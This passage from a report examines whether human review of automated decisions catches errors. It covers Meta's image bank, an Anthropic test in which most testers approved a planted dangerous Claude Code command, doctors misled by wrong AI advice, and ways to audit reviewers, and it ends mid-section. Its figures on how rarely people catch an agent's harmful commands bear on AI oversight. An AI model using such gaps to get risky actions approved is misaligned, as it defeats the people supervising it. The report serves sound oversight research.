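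Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Adding it should also have required a second reviewer's agreement. The second reviewer either made the same mistake or agreed without checking, and the entry would be the same in either case. Skitka found that a second crew member made no difference, which is a reason not to put much trust in requiring a second reviewer.

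The user appealed, but Meta kept the post down, now saying it broke a different rule, against inciting violence. After the Board took up the case, Meta reviewed the post again, decided that the cartoon broke neither rule, and restored it about a month after removing it.

The software had also removed other people's posts of the same cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (97.7%), but the image stayed in the bank throughout.

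#### Why these reversals are better evidence

In insurance, a successful appeal is weak evidence about whether unappealed denials were wrong, because the people who didn't appeal may have different medical needs. Who appealed hardly matters in the Meta case, because the software had removed every post for containing the same picture. Once Meta accepted that the picture broke no rule, the unappealed removals were wrong too, except for any post whose text broke a rule. Meta reversed all the removals.

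The case also gives a catch rate, which is rare in public records. All 215 appeals concerned wrong removals, so the moderators who heard them caught 210 errors (97.7%) and missed five. That rate shows that Meta's human review of appeals was not just nominal approval of the software's decisions.

When a Meta moderator restored a post, the software went on removing other copies, and each user had to notice and complain separately. Unlike UnitedHealth's coordinators, who allegedly faced discipline if they acted on the errors they saw, Meta's moderators were free to act, but their decisions did not reach the database that was causing the errors.

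Meta has a system that looks for banked images that lead to many successful appeals. The Oversight Board reports that the system alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone able to judge the cartoon.

Meta could have re-examined the image long before the 210th reversal. Suppose moderators wrongly restore a forbidden image in one of every five appeals, and judge each appeal independently. Five straight reversals would then happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times. If Meta re-examined every image after five straight reversals, the first five appeals of each of 100,000 correctly banked images would lead to about 32 needless checks in total, which is far less work than hearing hundreds of appeals about a single mistake.

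#### Meta's reply

Meta said that some delay is normal when it reviews alerts, but it did not tell the Board when it would have dealt with this one. It also refused to let the Board publish the total number of removals, because it did not think the number accurately reflected the quality of its matching systems. This objection has some merit, since the total depends heavily on how many people shared the cartoon, and one bad entry can cause thousands of wrong removals if the image is popular. But without the total, outsiders can't work out what share of users appealed, or how many lost their posts without complaining.

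The Board wanted Meta to re-examine banked images that attract many successful appeals, to limit how long that takes, and to publish the rate of mistaken entries for each rule. Meta said that it usually checks individual banks, which makes an overall figure for a rule hard to produce, and that it was developing a single measure of accuracy. Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that teams without a way to flag such images for re-review were building one. It was also testing a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to find the common cause of wrong removals.

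Insurers could also group appeals by cause. If patients won nearly every appeal about one test on the PxDx list, Cigna would have good reason to re-examine that entry, even if only a few people appealed. Those wins would be weaker evidence of a bad entry than in the cartoon case, because one patient may need a test that another with the same diagnosis code does not. Outsiders can't currently do this analysis. KFF notes that insurers need not break down their appeal results by type of service, and the proposed federal rule would not change that.

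### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to complain to a platform about a content removal. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. A platform could meet the letter of this rule by having a moderator confirm whatever the software suggests, much as an insurer can meet a requirement for a doctor's decision by having a doctor sign decisions in batches.

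The law also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Together with the number of removals, these figures are enough to calculate limits on how many removals were wrong, which can't be done with the 2025 American insurance data. Platforms must also report indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. These are much more useful if they come from rechecking a random sample of posts, because indicators based on successful complaints would be biased by who complains.

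Platforms must also report the median time they take to decide complaints. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it is an upper limit on how long a moderator can have looked at a typical case. If the median is three days, a moderator could still have spent only a few seconds on each case. But if a platform reported a median of two minutes, at least half of its complaints would have received no more than two minutes of review, which may be enough for a cartoon but far too little for an hour-long video.

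## Whether approvers catch planted and accidental errors

Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody complains about, often long after a reviewer has approved them. Planting errors shows whether reviewers catch them, without waiting for a complaint. Airports and some makers of police software do this routinely, and researchers have now tried it with doctors and with people who approve a coding agent's commands.

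Accidental errors can also test reviewers, if someone later works out which recommendations were wrong. For example, a fault may make a program give wrong advice for months, or a chatbot may invent a court case.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Claude Code asked for permission before it acted, as usual, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

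Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic put the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
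| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A second safeguard is most useful for the errors that the first one misses, but the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

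Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Mitchell and colleagues had predicted this kind of decline in people who supervise agents. Part of it could have another cause. Testers who read every command get through fewer of them, so those who reached 50 requests may include a larger share of people who had been clicking quickly from the start.

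Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can only estimate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. People refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were about 11 percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. That gives a d′ of about 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the attentive railway clerk. After 50 requests, the testers would be approving 95% of dangerous commands and 97% of harmless ones, which would make their approval almost entirely nominal.

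### Routine requests and plans

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate in ordinary use suggests that many people click through reflexively. The test with the planted command is much better evidence of this because it shows what people did when they should have refused.

Users are far more critical of plans than of permission requests, and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A permission request may show her a single line of code while she is thinking about something else. The difference suggests that people still read at least some of what the agent shows them.

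But a user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind or prefers a different method, so a rejection doesn't always mean she caught an error. Nobody planted bad plans to see how many would get through, so the catch rate for plans is unknown.

Many Claude Code users no longer approve each command. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, often one broad enough to allow nearly anything. Like an entry in Meta's image banks, such a rule automatically applies one human decision to later cases.

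### Limits of the Claude Code study

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A programmer who thinks a deletion can't affect anything she cares about may sensibly approve it. On her own company's database, she would probably look harder, and she would also know which files were irreplaceable. Other features of the study should have made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look reasonable.

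Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it built the automated check, paid for the study and published the figures while announcing that the check would replace manual approval as the default for most of its customers. The comparison between people and the check depends heavily on which dangerous commands the study used, because commands like those the check was designed to stop would favour the check. The testers' low catch rate depends less on that choice, though commands that were hard for people to recognise as dangerous would have lowered it.

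Only a very large correction for all this would change the conclusion. Even if people working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59%.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Users also chose between the two modes, and those who kept approving by hand may have been doing riskier work.

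Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That is good advice if people do much better when reviewing a few serious commands on a system they know than testers do when facing dozens of routine ones. The figures on plans make this plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval in more sessions than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Judging by the test, when they stop approving each command they may lose a check that stops only about one dangerous command in seven. If they spend that time watching what the agent produces, they could easily catch more than they did before.

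The Decoder reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these pauses it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval or confirmation. Choosing between approaches is more like reviewing a plan than granting permission, so users may give it some thought.

On the platform where customers build their own agents, 87% of agent actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. The typical stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, long enough to do damage before anyone looks. Nobody has reported planting an error in a session that a user was only watching, so the catch rate for this kind of supervision is unknown.

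According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that requiring manual approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The August test supports this argument for long streams of routine commands. It doesn't show that users who step in only when they see a problem will notice it in time.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors are better trained in the task they are checking than most people who approve an agent's requests, and they have more reason to take a mistake seriously. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside their usual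 references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The doctors with error-free suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed suggestions did so in 76.1%. For diagnostic reasoning, the first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. That score also counted the evidence the doctors cited and the next steps they proposed.

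These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with flawed suggestions were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The errors would then have lowered their accuracy in those cases by almost 30 percentage points.

Some of those right answers may have come from doctors who never saw the bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. A doctor who ignores a suggestion hasn't caught its error, and she might have done worse in a workplace where she had to approve the suggestion.

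#### Mammograms with made-up ratings

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, every radiologist saw a rating supposedly from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

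Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the automated suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

A reader who gives a wrong rating after a right suggestion must have overridden it, so the inexperienced readers overrode 20.3% of right suggestions. They corrected 19.8% of wrong ones. They may have rejected a few more wrong suggestions in favour of another wrong rating, but there is little sign that their rejections depended on whether the suggestion was right. The very experienced readers overrode 17.7% of right suggestions and corrected 45.5% of wrong ones, so their judgement clearly mattered, even though they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

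The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, so radiologists might catch a smaller share of the errors from a product that is seldom wrong. But they might also be more careful with a real patient.

A wrong suggestion can mislead people as well as escape their notice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy to well below baseline, so some of them must have abandoned a judgement that would have been right.

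### Drafts that clinicians rewrite

Clinicians treat some AI output much more sceptically. Several health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician can send, edit or discard. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians for 16 weeks, during which they sent 919 replies. They wrote 42% of these from scratch and kept a tenth or less of the draft in more than half of the others, so about three quarters of all replies contained little or no AI-written text.

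*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York used 19.4% of the AI-drafted responses. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that few clinicians elsewhere used such drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed changes before being sent.

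These clinicians were not approving whatever the software wrote. But no one had planted errors in the drafts, so the studies don't measure how often clinicians catch them. A clinician may discard an accurate draft because it is too long or sounds cold. In one Dutch example, the draft advised a patient who had recently had norovirus to wait up to three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician told the patient to wait four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and expressed sympathy. The reply shows that the clinician thought independently, but it doesn't show whether she would have noticed a dangerous mistake in a draft she liked.

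*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about 88%. That is a much higher catch rate than in the Claude Code study or the mammogram experiment. A garbled word is easy to see, and a clinician reviewing her own note remembers what she said. According to the review, omissions may be harder to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-written draft.

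### Frequent changes that made predictions worse

People can also intervene often without correcting the errors that matter. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family social and economic status, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers made the two sources almost equally accurate. Recommendations were submitted unchanged for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust them. Everyone earned more for accurate predictions.

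People who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so their review was not nominal. But it made the results slightly worse. Their final predictions missed by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for the recommendations that nobody could change.

Sele and Chugunova then looked at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 points. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the more accurate ones. When they adjusted, they moved the worst recommendations by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the others. If we treat only the large errors as wrong, the catch rate was four percentage points lower than the false override rate.

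Laziness probably doesn't explain the participants' failure. They saw the same nine facts the model had used, and nobody told them how earlier predictions had turned out. When a student did far better than those facts would suggest, participants could not have predicted it from the profile. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or people with more information, might have improved the predictions.

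### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had the extra information that the Swiss participants lacked. Green cited their agency as an exception to his view that people can't supervise algorithms. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the program labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

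The county later discovered that a fault had made the software read some records as zeros, so workers had been seeing wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores up to December 2017 and compared them with what the workers did.

Of all the cases labelled mandatory, workers sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and at most 34% of the right ones, even though each override needed a supervisor. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

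The workers seem to have been responding to real need. When social workers visited the families with underestimated scores in that range, they opened a case or provided services for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others. The workers did not ignore the program either. After the program arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

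The study has limits, most of which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. The errors were often mild. A score counted as right if it matched what the program would have calculated from correct data, even if it misjudged the child's actual danger. Workers may also have had good reasons to investigate a family whatever the score. They showed no strong tendency to discount overestimates, except among the highest scores, and more than half of the wrong mandatory labels still led to an investigation.

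The workers also seem not to have discovered the fault itself, though De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the screen had shown the data behind each score. The workers corrected individual cases because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Their approval depended on whether the score was right, so it was not nominal, even if none of them knew the program was broken. An agency that relies on reviewers to report a faulty system may therefore not learn of the fault, even if the reviewers are good at their jobs.

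### Invented cases in court filings

When lawyers use a chatbot to help draft a legal argument, it sometimes cites a court decision that doesn't exist. Whoever signs and submits the document is approving that citation, and could catch the error with a quick search for the case.

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material in legal filings. The total rose from about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Those responsible include people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

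Charlotin's quarterly count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 by late November, which would come to about 200 for the full quarter if the pace holds. These counts may still rise as he finds more cases. They add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the total for earlier years. If all these numbers cover the same kinds of decision, he has found more than 200 of those older cases since the end of 2025.

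He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, people who sign court documents are receiving fewer invented cases and may not have become any better at catching them. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The count of 2,334 is a minimum number of missed errors, because Charlotin tracks only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem and so leaves out false citations that no judge noticed. Nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers found and deleted before filing, so the count can't provide a catch rate, and it is hard to say whether 2,334 is many. It does show that approval can fail even in good conditions. A lawyer has the training to check a citation and complete authority to remove it, and she may have to explain herself to a judge if she leaves a false one in.

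### Why some reviewers caught more than others

The table compares how often people rejected wrong recommendations with how often they rejected right ones, where the studies allow it.

| Reviewers | Rejected when wrong | Rejected when right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers | 13.6% | about 3%, if they behaved like ordinary users |
| Inexperienced radiologists | at least 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Very experienced radiologists | at least 45.5% | 17.7% |
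| Allegheny call workers, mandatory labels | 43% | at most 34% |
| Swiss participants | 60% of large errors | 64% of smaller errors |

The Swiss participants rejected the most recommendations and were the worst at choosing which to reject. They differed most obviously from the Allegheny call workers in having only information the model had already used. The call workers had the telephone call and the original records, and a clinician correcting her own note has her memory of the appointment.

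Access to information can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude Code testers had the dangerous command on their screens and the lawyers could have looked up the invented cases. Both groups could also finish the task without using that information. A tester can click "approve" without having formed any opinion about the command. An Allegheny worker, by contrast, has to listen to the call first, so she has a view of the family that doesn't depend on the score, and a clinician answering a patient usually has some idea of what she wants to say.

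*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* makes a related argument about RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment first and then press one button to validate it or another to modify it, so they never have to state their own judgement. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the assessment acts as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far from. The agreement rate alone can't prove this, but the mammogram experiment is consistent with it, since those radiologists also saw a rating beside each image.

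People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. That may help explain why reviewers fixed most of the errors in dictated notes while the programmers in Dissanayake's study fixed only 39% of hidden mistakes in code. Difficulty doesn't explain why the testers approved clearly dangerous commands. They had already approved a long series of harmless requests, whereas most people who edit a dictated note or a drafted reply find something to change. This fits the evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare. Frequent errors don't guarantee attention, however. The radiologists saw wrong ratings in nearly a third of the later cases and still mostly followed them.

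**Skill at the underlying task** seems to help in several settings. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong ratings as the inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of an error from following wrong AI advice were about a tenth as high with a higher level of training (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images. Training in AI may help less. Wrong advice still misled the Pakistani doctors after their 20-hour course, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course had helped at all.

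None of these studies varied information, effort, rarity and skill separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. Skill may be the hardest to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had learned to make decisions before the program existed, and ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If that experience is why they caught wrong scores, the county may need to have new workers practise on calls without a score.

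## How to test whether review in an AI deployment is nominal

An organisation can learn much more about its own reviewers than a court, a journalist or a customer can, because it has the logs, can ask other people to decide the same cases, and can plant errors. The table lists four tests, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | Data it needs | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
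| Reading the logs | Times, clicks and decisions for each reviewer | Careful and careless reviewers can leave the same record |
| Blind second review of approved cases | A random sample, the full evidence and competent second reviewers | The second reviewers may make the same mistakes as the first |
| Recording a decision before the recommendation appears | The first decision, the recommendation and the final decision | Having to decide first changes how people work |
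| Planting errors | Realistic wrong recommendations, and a way to withdraw those that reviewers approve | Reviewers may recognise the tests |

### Reading the logs

An organisation can measure how long a proper check takes, which outsiders had to guess for Cigna's claims. It could give several experienced reviewers 30 ordinary cases, a few of them containing errors, and record the shortest time per case in which anyone reliably found the errors. If that reading floor is 60 seconds and reviewers average 15, they can have checked at most a quarter of their cases properly. The floor has to include time to read the evidence as well as the recommendation. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read a 500-word case note, plus time to look anything up.

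A low average review time can still be reasonable if reviewers choose well which cases to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI program's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for marks the program was likely to get wrong, concentrating on borderline answers, or concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Only the first two are sensible ways to use limited time, but all three would produce a log with a few long reviews and many short ones.

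Reviewers who check properly should usually take longer over harder cases. A railway clerk who checks claims by looking up every train needs about four times as long for a journey with four trains as for a journey with one. If she spends 20 seconds on both, she probably isn't looking them up. But the company should also check what her screen shows. If the program reduces every claim to a two-line summary, she may be reading everything she can see, and the company needs to change the display. For a coding agent, the same test is to compare how long a user takes to approve a change with the number of lines in it. Longer approval times for longer changes are only mildly reassuring, because scrolling through a long change also takes longer.

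The log may also record whether reviewers opened the evidence. An organisation should calculate how often they did so for each kind of recommendation, because reviewers may check some kinds less carefully than others. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the 2026 findings on recruitment by the ICO, the British regulator, describes a hiring manager who can see each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she looks mainly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

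Suppose the program rates 100 applications green, 60 amber and 40 red. The manager opens all the green files, half of the amber ones and two of the red ones. She has opened 66% of all the files but only 5% of the red ones, which belong to the people she was most likely to reject.

If an organisation assigns cases at random, comparing its reviewers can prove that at least one of them is making mistakes. Suppose two clerks each receive 2,000 claims, and one overrides 10 recommendations while the other overrides 100. Random assignment gives each clerk about the same number of wrong recommendations, x. The first clerk must have missed at least x − 10 of them, and the second must have made at least 100 − x false overrides. Together they made at least 90 mistakes, whatever x is, though chance differences between the two sets of claims could change this figure slightly. You can't tell from the log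 which clerk made the mistakes. The calculation fails if a supervisor sends the difficult claims to one clerk.

### Deciding approved cases again

Logs don't show which approvals were wrong. To find out, an organisation can have other people decide a random sample of the approved cases again, using the full evidence but without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, distinguishes between two people reviewing a decision in sequence, where the second sees the first's decision and confirms or challenges it, and in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided. Only parallel review is much use as a test, because in sequence a person who tends to approve whatever she sees will also approve her colleague's decision.

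Suppose the railway company's program makes 10,000 recommendations and its clerks override 60. The company draws 500 of the 9,940 approved recommendations at random and has experienced staff decide those claims again, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. The staff find that 20 of the 500 (4%) were wrong.

- Errors the clerks missed: 4% of 9,940, or about 398.
- All wrong recommendations, if the 60 overrides were right: 398 + 60 = 458.
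- Catch rate: 60 / 458, or about 13%.

Allowing for chance in the sample, probably between 2.6% and 6.1% of the approvals were wrong. That would mean the clerks missed about 260 to 610 errors and caught only about 9% to 19% of the wrong recommendations.

Assuming that every override was right favors the clerks. If only 40 of the 60 were right, the clerks caught about 9% of the errors. To find out how many were right, the company could have the second reviewers decide the 60 overridden claims too, mixed in with the others. This would take three more hours.

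#### When the second reviewers are wrong

Mistakes by the second reviewers can affect the estimate more than chance does. If they wrongly object to 2% of sound approvals, about half of the 20 errors they reported are false alarms, and the clerks' catch rate is about 23%. If they instead overlook half of the real errors, the catch rate is about 7%. Having a third person examine the 20 disputed claims would remove false alarms but would not find errors that both earlier reviewers missed. Past a few hundred cases, the company would probably gain more from better second reviewers than from a larger sample.

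Colleagues may also miss the same errors. The EDPS describes experiments by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a lender drew its second reviewers from the same staff as the first, they might approve the same unfair refusals, and the lender would find very few errors. It would do better to hire some second reviewers from outside.

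#### Choosing the sample

The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more errors for the same work, but the organisation must then weight the results by group size. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,940 approved recommendations had low confidence scores. The company checks 250 of these and finds 20 wrong (8%), then checks 250 of the other 8,940 and finds two wrong (0.8%). The clerks therefore missed about 80 errors in the first group and 72 in the second, or 152 in total. Without weighting, the 22 errors found in 500 cases would give an estimate of 437.

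Sampling also comes too late for most of the people affected, as the EDPS points out. In the original example, the company can correct the 20 wrong decisions it found. It has good reason to believe that its files contain about 380 more, but it doesn't know which ones they are.

### Deciding before the recommendation appears

Blind second review can show how many errors a clerk approved, but not why she approved them. She may have misjudged the claims, or she may have judged them correctly and changed her mind when she saw the recommendation. An organisation can find out which happened by having her record a decision before the recommendation appears. The EDPS suggests that auditors consider this arrangement and reports that some hospitals' procedures for AI-assisted radiology encourage clinicians to work this way.

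Suppose a clerk decides 1,000 claims before seeing the program's answers, which differ from hers in 60 cases. The company only has to establish the right answer for those 60, and it finds that the program was right in 40 and the clerk in 20. She switched to the program's answer almost as often when it was wrong (17 of 20 cases, or 85%) as when it was right (36 of 40, or 90%). In the 20 cases where the program was wrong, she had already reached the correct answer but kept it in only three, so telling her to look more carefully at the claims would not address the main problem.

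The test misses mistakes that the clerk and the program both make. It also depends on the clerk giving an honest first answer. If the program recommends paying 80% of claims, she could enter "pay" every time and agree with it on 80% of them. The company can detect this by checking whether her first answers are any better than always entering "pay".

A reviewer who has to decide before seeing the recommendation may pay more attention than she normally would, so her results may make the ordinary process look better than it is. One remedy is to have reviewers decide first in a random tenth of cases. A blind second review of approvals from both groups would then show how many more errors get through when reviewers see the recommendation first.

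The method is harder to apply to a coding agent, because a user often can't say in advance which command the agent should run. Before she sees the agent's plan, she could still record which files it may change and which actions she would refuse. If she later approves a plan that breaks those limits, she either changed her mind for a reason or did not read the plan.

### Planting errors

The railway company could plant an error by taking a claim it has already checked, reversing the program's correct recommendation, and putting the claim in a clerk's queue. The clerk knows that tests happen but not when. If she approves the wrong recommendation, the company withdraws it before the passenger gets a letter.

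The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones. If blind second review shows that most mistakes come from matching a ticket to the wrong train, the company should mostly plant errors of that kind. Misspelt names would be easier to plant and catch, but the catch rate would apply only to misspelt names. The company should also count how often clerks override correct recommendations during the test, because a clerk who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

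Even a small test can expose very poor review. If clerks catch none of 30 planted errors, their catch rate for that kind of error is probably below 10%, because people who catch 10% would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time. If they catch none of n errors, the likely upper limit on their catch rate is about 3/n. Small tests measure less extreme rates poorly. If the clerks catch 15 of 30, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 33% to 67%, which is too wide a range to rank one clerk above another. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and clerks who caught errors at that rate would catch about four of 30.

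#### Airports and police reports

Airports use planted errors during ordinary work. Threat Image Projection software adds realistic but fake images of dangerous objects to security screeners' X-ray screens at unpredictable times. The screener has to respond as if the object were real, and the system then immediately shows whether she found or missed it.

X-ray screening suits this method well. The planted object exists only as an image, so missing it doesn't let a weapon onto an aircraft. The right answer is also beyond dispute, which is rarely true of a decision about a job applicant.

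The EDPS presents the technology mainly as a way to keep people alert when real failures are rare, but this effect can distort a measurement of how many errors reviewers normally catch. People tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. If 50 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the organisation plants 50 more, it doubles the error rate. An organisation that plants errors for one month and then stops will therefore probably overestimate how many its reviewers catch for the rest of the year. An airport that plants images permanently avoids this problem.

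Axon, which makes police body cameras, reportedly offers a similar option in Draft One, its software for drafting police reports from the cameras' recordings. A police department can have the software insert mistakes that the officer must remove. An absurd sentence in the middle of a report would show whether the officer had read that far, but not whether she would notice that the draft attributed a threat to the wrong man, because she would have to compare the text with her memory or the recording. The department could plant subtler mistakes, but any she missed might end up as evidence against someone unless the software removed them.

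### Risks of testing

The police example shows that planted errors can affect real decisions. The worse the reviewers are, the more planted errors the organisation has to retrieve. If the railway clerks catch 13% of 30 planted errors, they will approve about 26. The company therefore needs a delay between approval and effect, and a list of planted cases that somebody outside the team checks at the end of each day. It must also remove these cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to train the program. Software that keeps the displayed recommendation separate from the action avoids the problem, as it did in Anthropic's Claude Code study.

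Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. A planted claim may have no earlier correspondence, or a customer number from an unused range, and colleagues will warn each other about cases they have seen before. The organisation can check for this by comparing the share of planted errors that clerks catch with the share of real errors they catch, as estimated by blind second review. If clerks catch 90% of planted errors but only an estimated 13% of real ones, they have learned to spot the planted cases, or the planted errors are too easy.

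Some organisations will be tempted to increase review times directly. Suppose the railway company disables the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds. Every review in the log will now last at least 30 seconds, even if the clerk spent that time reading her email. The delay might help a clerk who would otherwise have clicked by reflex, but the company can no longer use short times to find clerks who approve recommendations without reading them.

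An override quota can do more harm. In the worked example, the clerks overrode 60 of 10,000 recommendations and missed about 398 errors. If the company demands 300 overrides and the clerks choose the extra 240 at random, they will catch about ten more errors but reject about 230 correct recommendations, giving those passengers the wrong answer. The override rate rises fivefold, while the catch rate rises from 13% to 15%.

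Scrutiny can reduce the number of overrides as well as increase it. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's labour offices discouraged or banned changes to the profiling program's results because they feared questions from higher authorities.

### What regulators want organisations to show

British, European and American authorities have recently described the evidence that would persuade them that review is real. Most of it is about the conditions for good review, with very little about how many errors reviewers catch.

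#### Britain

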